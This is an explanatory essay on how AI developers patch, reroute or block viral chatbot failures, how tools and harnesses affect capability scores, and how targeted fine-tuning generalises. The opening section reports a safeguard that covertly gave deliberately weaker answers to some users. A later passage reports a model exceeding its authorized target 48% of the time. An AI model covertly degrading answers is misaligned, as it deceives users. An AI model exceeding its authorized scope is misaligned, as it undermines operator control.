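These routers are all publicly known, though ChatGPT's original one didn't tell users which model had answered. But some suspected fixes for viral failures are secret. TechRadar's reporter thought OpenAI had hard-coded the strawberry answer, and to a user that would look the same as OpenAI secretly sending the question to a tool or a stronger model.

The best-documented hidden intervention made answers worse. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, a safety disclosure document, described a safeguard against requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. These included requests for help building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable would give a deliberately weaker answer without the user knowing. Anthropic estimated that this would affect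 about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers and developers protested within hours, and one critic called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible and to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests.

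This case shows that Anthropic, a leading developer, was prepared to change answers without telling the people who received them. The public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it, and nobody is known to have detected it from the answers. Detection would have been hard because the change affected only 0.03% of traffic. A tester sending ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would then still have to notice that the answer was weaker than it should be.

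No comparable public evidence shows that a company secretly routes viral questions to get them right. People suspect it mostly because of cases like cranberry, which have other explanations. Two users getting different answers to the same question isn't proof of hidden routing either, since a single model can give both answers, as Opper's repeated runs showed. And if OpenAI had secretly sent the car wash question to a stronger model before claiming success on it, TechRadar's reporter would probably have got a better answer. Companies could still be secretly routing other questions.

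### Signs an outsider can check

A long wait for an easy answer suggests that the system ran a tool or switched to a slower model, but a prompt that makes the model write more, such as Jo's template, also slows the answer. The time to the end of the answer is a better measure than the time to the first words, because OpenAI says that since 7 October 2026 GPT-6 has been able to begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools. It is especially useful when compared with the times for similar questions.

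Visible code is much stronger evidence for a tool than missing code is against one. When someone shares a read-only copy of a Codex chat, OpenAI leaves out the tool calls and command output, so a reader could mistake a program's work for the model's. Even experts can miss tool calls. One of Santillana's test programs reported that his retrained model had made no calls in eight attempts, because the program deleted the opening and closing tokens before looking for them. After he fixed that line, it found calls in all eight.

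The most useful check is to send the same question through the API, which normally gives the model no tools unless the tester supplies them. On Claude's API, Anthropic doesn't switch models unless the customer has set that up, and a blocked request returns a stop reason. If the model gets the count right many times without tools, it probably doesn't need one. If the app is right and the API is wrong, something in the app made the difference, but this comparison can't show whether it was the prompt, a tool or a router.

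The comparison is fair only if both sides use the same model at the same thinking level, and the name in the menu may not identify the model. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT subscriber who picks GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at most levels but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. The API also runs on the AI developer's computers, so even a careful comparison can't rule out undisclosed software.

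## Does success with tools count as the AI's capability?

When a chatbot counts the r's in "cranberry" by running a program, the user gets the right number, but people disagree about whether the AI can count letters. They disagree partly because "the AI" can mean either the model or the whole system. Specifying which one doesn't settle the disagreement, though, because each side also relies on claims that are true only in some cases.

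The argument for counting success with tools runs as follows:

1. We judge people by what they can do with ordinary aids, such as a pencil or a calculator.
2. Users deal with the system and not with the model alone.
3. Choosing the right tool, using it properly and checking its output is itself a skill.
4. So success with tools is a capability of the AI.

The argument against has a different set of premises:

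1. The tool may do the very part of the task that the tester wanted to measure.
2. A success that depends on a tool says nothing about tasks for which no tool exists.
3. The credit may belong to the engineers who built the harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and attempts.
4. So success with tools is not a capability of the AI.

Both conclusions are too strong. A tool that might do the tested part doesn't always do it. And we judge people with their aids only some of the time. For example, a teacher can allow calculators in physics and ban them in a mental arithmetic test without contradicting herself.

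### Three ways to count the r's in "cranberry"

Suppose a user asks how many r's are in "cranberry" and the chatbot correctly answers three. It could have got there in several ways.

If the model writes and runs a short Python program, the claim that tool use is a skill is well supported, because the model chose the tool and wrote the code itself. The skill should carry over to other tasks, since a model that can write this program can probably count the commas in a contract. But if the tester wanted to know whether the model has learned how its tokens are spelled, the program's answer is no evidence, because Python did the part being tested.

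Alternatively, the developer's software might detect the words "how many" and run a letter counter before the model receives the question. The model only has to repeat a number. By the argument from skill, the model gets no credit, because the engineers chose the tool. A crude detector would also run the counter on "How many people live in Strawberry, Arizona?" and miss "Does cranberry have two r's or three?" The user who asked the original question is still better off, so this is a success of the system, though a narrow one.

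The chatbot might also search the web and find an article that gives the answer. That is what a user wants when asking for opening hours or a train time. But a tester who asks a riddle wants to know whether the system can solve it, and finding a published solution doesn't show that. Searching well is a skill, but it helps only with questions that somebody has already answered in public, so it won't help with a riddle written this morning.

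These cases differ in how much would still work after a small change to the question, and in whether the model or somebody else made the choices. They also weaken the premise about tasks without tools. It holds for a letter counter, which only counts letters, but less well for Python, because a model that writes its own programs can often make the missing tool. It holds fully for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as judging whether an apology sounds sincere.

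### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about people. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to go to a museum in New York, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, provided that he has it constantly at hand, finds things in it easily and trusts what it contains. More tentatively, they add that he must have accepted the information earlier.

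These conditions make the comparison with pencils and calculators more precise. Python meets the first condition fairly well in a chat product where it is always on. A harness that engineers assemble for one benchmark doesn't, because ordinary users never have it. A program the model wrote itself is also more like Otto's notes than a counter somebody else installed is.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two leading critics of the extended mind thesis, replied in "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001) that being closely connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it. A pencil may be essential for long division, but it doesn't think. On their view, a model that calls Python gets help with counting but doesn't count. That is a good reason not to say that the model has learned to count. The success still matters, though, because a tester mostly needs to know what will happen on the next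 task, and can find that out without deciding whether Python is part of the model's thinking.

### The Tower of Hanoi without tools

In a much-debated experiment from June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

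Shojaee and colleagues, who worked at Apple, stated the rules in the prompt and asked for the complete list of moves. A simulator checked every move. The researchers ran 25 samples per model at each size, with a budget of up to 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models. Claude with extended thinking was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with more. As the models approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of budget left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, made no real difference. The researchers suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

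Critics first blamed the output limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that output grows very quickly if a model has to print the whole list of moves at every step. At the paper's estimate of ten tokens per move, six disks would take about 20,000 tokens and seven about 81,000. Seven disks would therefore exceed the budget, and the models failed at close to that number. But a model that prints the list only once needs about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and wouldn't exceed the budget until 13 disks. The evidence favors the Apple team on this point. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a budget of just 30,000 tokens, and no answer hit the limit.

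The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) noted that the Apple team had included unsolvable cases, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had marked the models wrong for failing them. It also reported that models solved solvable versions with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because those versions need a boat for four, which lets one pair ferry the others across one pair at a time by repeating the same trip. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They replied that models mostly failed from three pairs onward, even though the three-pair solution takes only 11 moves, and the unsolvable cases don't explain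 those failures.

In the reply most relevant to tools, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* asked several models for a function that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. It reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials for proper statistics. So the models apparently knew the method but couldn't write out all the moves themselves.

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they actually say, which tiredness and limited memory can impair. Similarly, a solver may know how to solve a puzzle but slip while carrying out the steps. A solver who gets each move right 99% of the time will finish 31 moves without error about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. A constant rate of slips could therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning. This would also explain why the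 algorithm in the prompt didn't help, since a solver who already knows the method gains nothing from reading it again.

Slips can't fully explain the failures. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so the length of the solution wasn't all that mattered. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the Apple team removed the randomness from its choice of words, which rules out bad luck in sampling but not mistakes in the model's preferred answer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse. A tool that keeps track of the disks apparently doesn't help if the model's trouble is choosing the next move.

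Shojaee and colleagues at Apple defended the ban on tools with the example of a student who complains about doing integrals by hand when software could do them instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. This is a sound defense of their own experiment. They also asked how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could be expected to write complex code, and the evidence on that question is mixed. The models did write a working program, but it is a standard textbook exercise that was probably in their training data, as the Apple team says.

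In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sided with Apple but conceded that many people also fail with eight disks. He said this is why people invented calculators, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of machines. By that standard, a model that reliably called Python would be a step in the right direction. Marcus objects that models don't write code reliably enough, but he gives no failure rate. One reader commented that an OpenAI model had solved nine disks, with an animation, and wondered whether the company had "tweaked it". It's unclear from the comment whether the model listed the moves itself or wrote a program.

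The Apple team acknowledged that tool use becomes informative when nobody has published code for a problem and the model has to work it out. Games that a model has never encountered come much closer to that condition than the Tower of Hanoi.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers, who between them can solve every game.

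In early September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same semi-private games, from harnesses that differed in how the model remembered things. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, replacing the older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

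| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

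Each headline figure is the best of six runs, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the worst adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points. The adapter runs also cost less at every level, since a model that retains its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again.

The comparison with Otto's notebook suggests that, in this case, the harness with more software around the model doesn't measure less of the model's own ability. In the Standard harness, Astra depends on whatever it wrote down, like Otto, while the adapter lets it keep its own earlier thoughts, as Inga does.

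OpenAI had made roughly this case in July about an earlier model, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It complained that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so it argued that the official score reflected an artificial handicap.

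François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize kept the Standard harness anyway, partly because it treats all companies alike and partly because it believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. Equal treatment is a good reason, but a belief about what AGI should be able to do doesn't show that 62.7% is the truer measure of Astra.

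Both companies' scores soon appeared in unequal comparisons. The July claim that Sol had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% compared a score on the public games with one on the semi-private games. In September, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW did this too, and gives 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol as the fair comparison. Because the harness stayed the same, that is still a very large improvement in the model.

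The same method, changing one part and holding the other fixed, helps decide how much credit the engineers deserve. Sol with OpenAI's two settings reached only 38.3% on the public games, so the settings alone can't explain Astra's near-perfect score. Opus 5's results are harder to interpret. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, against 30.16% in the official test. According to TNW, Opus 5 also completed every level in a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents presents its result as a sign of "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness", but it could equally be a sign of good engineering. Telling the two apart would require testing a much weaker model in the same harness. If that model also cleared the games, most of the credit would go to the harness.

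Astra is a clearer example of a model making its own tools. ARC Prize let it write and run code in an experimental harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, Astra itself wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. This is much stronger evidence for tool use as a skill than a textbook Tower of Hanoi program. ARC Prize still described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. If we judge the model with its tools because we judge people with theirs, the human testers should have tools too.

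Later models score at or near 100% on the benchmark. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's adapter score, so the November scores probably come from that kind of harness too. The November scores don't show whether the gap between the harnesses has closed. Smaller models still score far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5, at 2.82% in October.

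According to TNW, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that the AGI era had begun. ARC Prize's Mike Knoop answered that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Before any model came close, the foundation had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. That objection applies to both scores, so the choice of harness matters less to the AGI claim than the coverage suggested.

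### Whose question is it?

The Apple team's ban on tools makes sense for scientists who study cognition, because they want to know what the model can do alone. On long tasks, though, it may be impossible to test the model alone. A long game can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so some software has to decide what to keep in the model's input. The Standard harness is one way of doing this. Scientists can learn more by adding or removing one aid at a time. For instance, the 37-point gap suggests that Astra's notes leave out much of what it has worked out about a game, which neither score shows on its own.

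Risk assessors have the opposite interest. To find out whether an AI could help someone break into a power company, they need its strongest performance with every tool an attacker might add, regardless of who deserves the credit, because attackers can be good engineers too. Opus 5's official 30% on ARC-AGI-3 came from a minimal test. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, that score would have badly understated what people could get from the same model with a better harness. Assessors may also need to remove protections. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for Astra.

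Even when assessing risk, a tool can do so much that the result is little evidence of what the AI can do. If a search engine returns complete instructions for an attack, an assessor has to compare the AI with a person who has the same search engine and no AI to learn what the AI adds.

Buyers want to know how the product will perform with the settings they will have. For someone paying for ChatGPT or Codex, the adapter score is more relevant, because OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in those products. TNW objected that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system while "the thing on sale is a model". That is a fair warning for developers who call the API without those settings, but not for ChatGPT subscribers.

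The same article gives a better example of a score that buyers can't use. OpenAI at one point raised Sol's published score on the ExploitBench test from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model. A risk assessor might still prefer it, since it is closer to the most Sol can do.

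## When do companies switch a feature off instead of repairing it?

Most of the patches described so far aimed to improve the system's answers, but a company can also block a single query, a whole topic, a class of output such as pictures of people, or an entire feature. Blocking is usually quicker than a repair because nobody has to find out why the model failed. Companies tend to present these restrictions as temporary, and some are, but one of the best-known lasted at least eight years.

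### The missing gorillas in Google Photos

Google Photos sorts users' pictures by what they show. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had labeled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologized and removed the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021).

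More than two years later, Wired ran 40,000 animal pictures through Google Photos, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures. The app was good at finding pandas and poodles, and it also found baboons, gibbons and marmosets, but a search for any of the four removed words returned nothing. It found capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". The app could evidently still recognize many primates, but Google had blocked the words. A spokesperson confirmed the blocking to Wired and said that image labeling was "nowhere near perfect".

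In 2023 the New York Times ran a similar test and still found no gorillas. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. The decision is defensible, since few people search their photos for gorillas and another such mistake would be terrible. But Google had first excused the block by saying the technology was immature, and it kept the block while image recognition improved enormously. Because the app returns no gorillas either way, users can't tell from its results whether Google repaired the original confusion years ago or never tried.

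### Four more products

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations it could turn hostile or emotional, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that very long chats could confuse the model. It raised the limits to six and 60 within days, and to 30 and 300 by June. During that period it also let users choose between more precise and more creative styles. Raising a limit in steps is sensible because the company can check at each step whether the failure has come back. But while the limit was five, outsiders could not test whether the chatbot still went wrong in longer conversations.

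A year later, Google's Gemini chatbot often refused to make images of white people and produced racially diverse Nazis and Founding Fathers. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* says Google responded by removing image generation from the bot, but the pause that began on 22 February 2024 covered only images of people. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range made no sense, and that the model had become more cautious than intended. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within a few weeks, but it took six months. Google restored it in late August, at first for paying subscribers, with a new image model, Imagen 3, and more extensive testing. Gemini still would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of children.

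In December 2024, the iPhone software that summarizes notifications turned a BBC news alert into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. After complaints from the BBC and more errors, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 and said it was working on improvements. The summaries returned that September in iOS 26, with a warning that summarizing may change the meaning of a headline. Apple has published no error rates from before and after the pause, so the warning is the only change outsiders can confirm.

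The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were different because Grok was doing what users asked. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking it to edit photos of real women, and sometimes children, to make them appear nearly undressed. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse them but didn't stop the abuse. Five days later X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Journalists still got such images from Grok by other routes. There was no skill to repair, and a reliable restriction would have been the fix, so it makes little sense to ask when the feature will return.

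### Glue, rocks and AI Overviews

Google has the longest record of restricting a single feature, AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries above its ordinary search results. Google opened them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing one that suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, and others that recommended eating rocks. Platformer independently confirmed that Google was recommending one to three rocks a day. Some of the other screenshots were fake. Google said that summaries about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant had never appeared.

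At the end of the month, Google published an explanation of the errors. It said the model rarely invents things because the summaries draw on web pages, and that most errors come from misreading a query, misreading a page or having little good material. The rock answer was an example of the last problem. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and almost no website discussed it seriously. But a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it from The Onion, and the summary accurately repeated the article's advice but presented it as serious. The glue answer came from a discussion forum.

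Google said it had made "more than a dozen technical improvements" and described several of them. Some reduced the summaries' use of satire and humor, and of user-generated content where it could mislead. The rest limited when a summary would appear. Google got better at detecting nonsensical queries that shouldn't get a summary, restricted summaries for queries where they weren't proving helpful, and tightened the rules for health queries. It was already trying to keep summaries off hard news. None of the changes it described would make the model better at recognizing a joke, but it didn't describe them all.

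In the same post, Google said it prefers updates that help with broad sets of queries, including new ones, to simply fixing queries one by one. It also said it has processes for removing individual responses that break its policies. It had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary. That is not an error rate, because the policies cover harmful, obscene and similar content, and a summary can be wrong without being any of these.

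Checks by journalists gave mixed results. Platformer reported within days that the advice to eat rocks was gone, but The Verge found in June that Google still recommended glue when asked how much to put on pizza, now citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco. Roytburg (2024) tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue for Fortune and got no summary, which she took as a possible sign that Google had stepped in (*The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*).

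How far Google cut back overall is uncertain. Roytburg cites an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that the share of results with a summary fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figure and said BrightEdge's queries did not represent its search traffic. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) later claimed that Google briefly pulled the whole feature, but Google described only limits on the feature and told Fortune in June 2024 that summaries were still appearing on a large number of searches.

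### The liver-test queries

In January 2026 the Guardian investigated AI Overviews about health. Searches for the normal range of liver blood tests returned lists of numbers with little context, although the normal range depends on factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. Doctors warned that someone with serious liver disease could conclude their results were fine and skip a follow-up appointment.

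On 11 January the newspaper reported that summaries no longer appeared for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", or for the same question about liver function tests. Its reporters still got summaries when they searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the common abbreviation for liver function test.

Google neither confirmed that it had blocked the two queries nor explained how, saying that it does "not comment on individual removals within Search". It said that it works on broad improvements where summaries miss context and takes action under its policies where appropriate. It added that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites.

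Several hours after the Guardian's article, the reworded queries no longer returned summaries either, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its separate chatbot-style search. Two days after the article, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) found that the two original queries led to short excerpts from web pages.

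Google may have extended its block to any request for liver-test ranges, which would be the broad improvement it describes, or it may be fixing queries one by one by adding newly publicized phrases to a list. The reported checks can't distinguish the two because they used phrases the Guardian had already printed. A better check would have used unpublished wording, such as a question about a single liver enzyme.

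The first stage looks like a block on exact phrases, because the liver tests reversed Google's usual pattern. Google normally shows summaries much more often for questions than for bare keywords. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 64.7% of those in question form but only 9.5% of the rest. In the liver tests, the full questions lost their summaries and the keyword phrases kept them.

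Google left up other summaries that the Guardian had criticized, including some on cancer and mental health, because they linked to well-known and reputable sources. One criticized summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which is often the opposite of what doctors recommend. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust called the removal of the liver summaries "excellent news" but complained that Google could switch off the summary for a single search without dealing with health AI Overviews in general.

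### How much of health does Google restrict?

Google says it withholds summaries on some sensitive topics but doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders have to estimate them by running many searches. Xu and colleagues got summaries on 7.5% of political queries and 26.6% of health queries, compared with 13.7% overall. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, found in May 2026 that Google returned summaries for about 90% of queries on common medical conditions but about 42% of those on Traditional Chinese Medicine. Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, returned summaries on Chinese medicine more often than Google did.

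In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Google showed summaries for 96.4% of them, compared with the 26.6% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches. The gap is probably due in large part to length, since trending searches are mostly short phrases and the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words. Eight months after the liver-test removals, Google was still summarizing answers to nearly all of these detailed health questions.

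Google's summaries aren't necessarily reliable on topics where they rarely appear. Xu and colleagues broke the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Across 19 topics, they found no significant link between how often summaries appeared and how many of their claims lacked support. With only 19 topics they could easily have missed a moderate link, but there is no sign that Google restricts summaries most on the topics where they are worst.

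### Is it better to restrict or to wait for a repair?

The best argument for restricting a feature is that people keep reading wrong answers until a repair is ready. For 2,065 of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues scored, the physicians who wrote the HealthBench scoring rules had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. Google's summaries made at least one such claim in 22.2% of those cases. In one example, the claim to avoid was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, though in a sample it agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. The researchers urge Google to disable summaries, or refer people to a doctor, when questions become too complex or risky.

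Their own results show that if Google blocked summaries by risk alone, it would remove many of its best answers along with the harmful ones. On the 413 questions that called for sending the person to emergency or other care, the summaries did so with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. Mainly because of these questions, summaries scored higher for accuracy and completeness on the high-risk questions than on the others. A fixed message to see a doctor would keep the referral but lose the advice about what to do in the meantime.

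The effect of switching a feature off also depends on what people see instead. After the liver removals, Google showed excerpts from web pages, called featured snippets. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. Only 11% of the summaries and 7% of the snippets suggested consulting a medical professional. Snippets were also less often highly relevant, at 89% compared with 97% for summaries. Turning off a bad summary may therefore leave people with a bad excerpt or, because AI Mode is one click away, another AI answer.

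Restriction also makes the failure harder to study. Once Google has blocked a liver query, patient groups can't check whether the model would still leave out age and sex, and users stop sending complaints that might help to fix it. The company can go on testing privately, but it has less reason to hurry, and the restriction may stay in place for years, as it did with the gorilla label.

The published error rates of 22.2% and 11% cover only the summaries that Google chose to show, so Google could lower both by hiding more of its bad summaries, without improving the model. Users would benefit, but a researcher comparing the rates from year to year could mistake the drop for an improvement in the model.

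### What a blocked query shows

When Google shows no summary for a query, the model may still have written one. Hu and colleagues examined the code of Google's results pages for 1,508 queries and found that 157 of the pages contained a finished summary that Google had hidden from the user. Another 79 had no summary at all, so the model had written an answer in about two thirds of the cases where a user saw none.

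The hidden summaries were worse on average. About 16% of them had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and they contradicted the featured snippet more often when both were on the page. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. The rest of the hidden summaries were at least partly relevant, and some may have been fine, though relevance doesn't show whether a summary was correct.

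A single blocked query doesn't show whether the model would still fail or whether the company has fixed the problem. A tester should count it as no answer, separately from right and wrong ones. With many products, the tester could ask the model the same question through an API. That is harder with AI Overviews. Google says they run on a customized model tied to its search ranking systems, so a correct answer from another version of Gemini wouldn't show what the blocked summary would have contained.

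## Does a fix for one example carry over to similar cases?

Developers who want to repair a failure rather than block it usually train the model on new examples. This can permanently improve a skill. But no one can tell whether it did by asking only the publicized question, because a model that memorized the answer would give the same reply as one that learned the skill.

### What a model can learn from new examples

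The developer collects questions like the one the model got wrong, pairs them with correct answers, and trains the model further on them. For each example, the training program measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise that probability. The training doesn't include reasons for the answers, so the model can learn any pattern that fits the examples.

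If a developer trains against the car wash failure using only near-copies of the viral question, the model can get them all right by memorizing one answer. If the developer adds trips to gas stations and inspection centers, memorizing the viral wording is no longer enough, but the model can still get every example right by recommending driving whenever somebody asks whether to walk or drive. It needs to work out whether the errand requires the car only if some examples have the opposite answer, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card.

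| What the model learned | Car wash 50 m away, to wash the car | Gas station 50 m away, to fill the tank | Car wash 50 m away, to buy a gift card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous answer | Drive | Walk (wrong) | Drive (wrong), if the wording is close enough |
| A shortcut | Drive | Drive | Drive (wrong) |
| The skill | Drive | Drive | Walk |

A tester who asks only about errands that need a car can't tell the shortcut from the skill.

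### Letter counting after strawberry

In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of targeted training on letters. They asked GPT-4o how many r's are in each of 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small set of examples) using 7,790 other words and their r counts. Its error rate on the original words fell to 0.74%.

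The test words were new to the model, so it can't have memorized those answers. But the same tokens occur in many words, and the researchers think the model learned how many r's each token contains. If it learned only that, the training wouldn't help it count other letters. So they also tested it on a and m, and fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-4o on those letters.

| Model | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
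|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Training on "r" removed most of the errors on "m" but barely reduced those on "a". Training on "a" cut the errors on the other two letters roughly in half. Conde and colleagues conclude that the model was to some extent learning to count letters in general, as a person would. That is a little generous, because a person who can count r's can also count a's. They don't explain why "a" is different or say what kinds of mistakes disappeared. Part of the gain might come from correcting a general habit, such as reporting a letter that isn't in the word.

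Training on all 26 letters would probably repair letter counting in ordinary words, but it might not help with other spelling tasks. *CharBench* tests counting a letter separately from finding the letter at a given position, and a model could improve at one without the other. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that the numbers representing a token contain little information about any letter after the first, and that models reconstruct the rest in their later layers. The paper concluded that spelling a word out is a learned task, and that success at it doesn't extend to reversing a word or inserting a letter.

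OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published their letter-counting examples, so outsiders can only try variants on the finished chatbots. Rabe and colleagues did this on 16 November 2025. By then the most advanced models could count the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but small changes still produced wrong answers. Gemini failed when they misspelled the word with an extra r and added a parenthesis, and chatbots also miscounted letters in misspelled and invented words. Invented words are good variants because no web page gives their letter counts.

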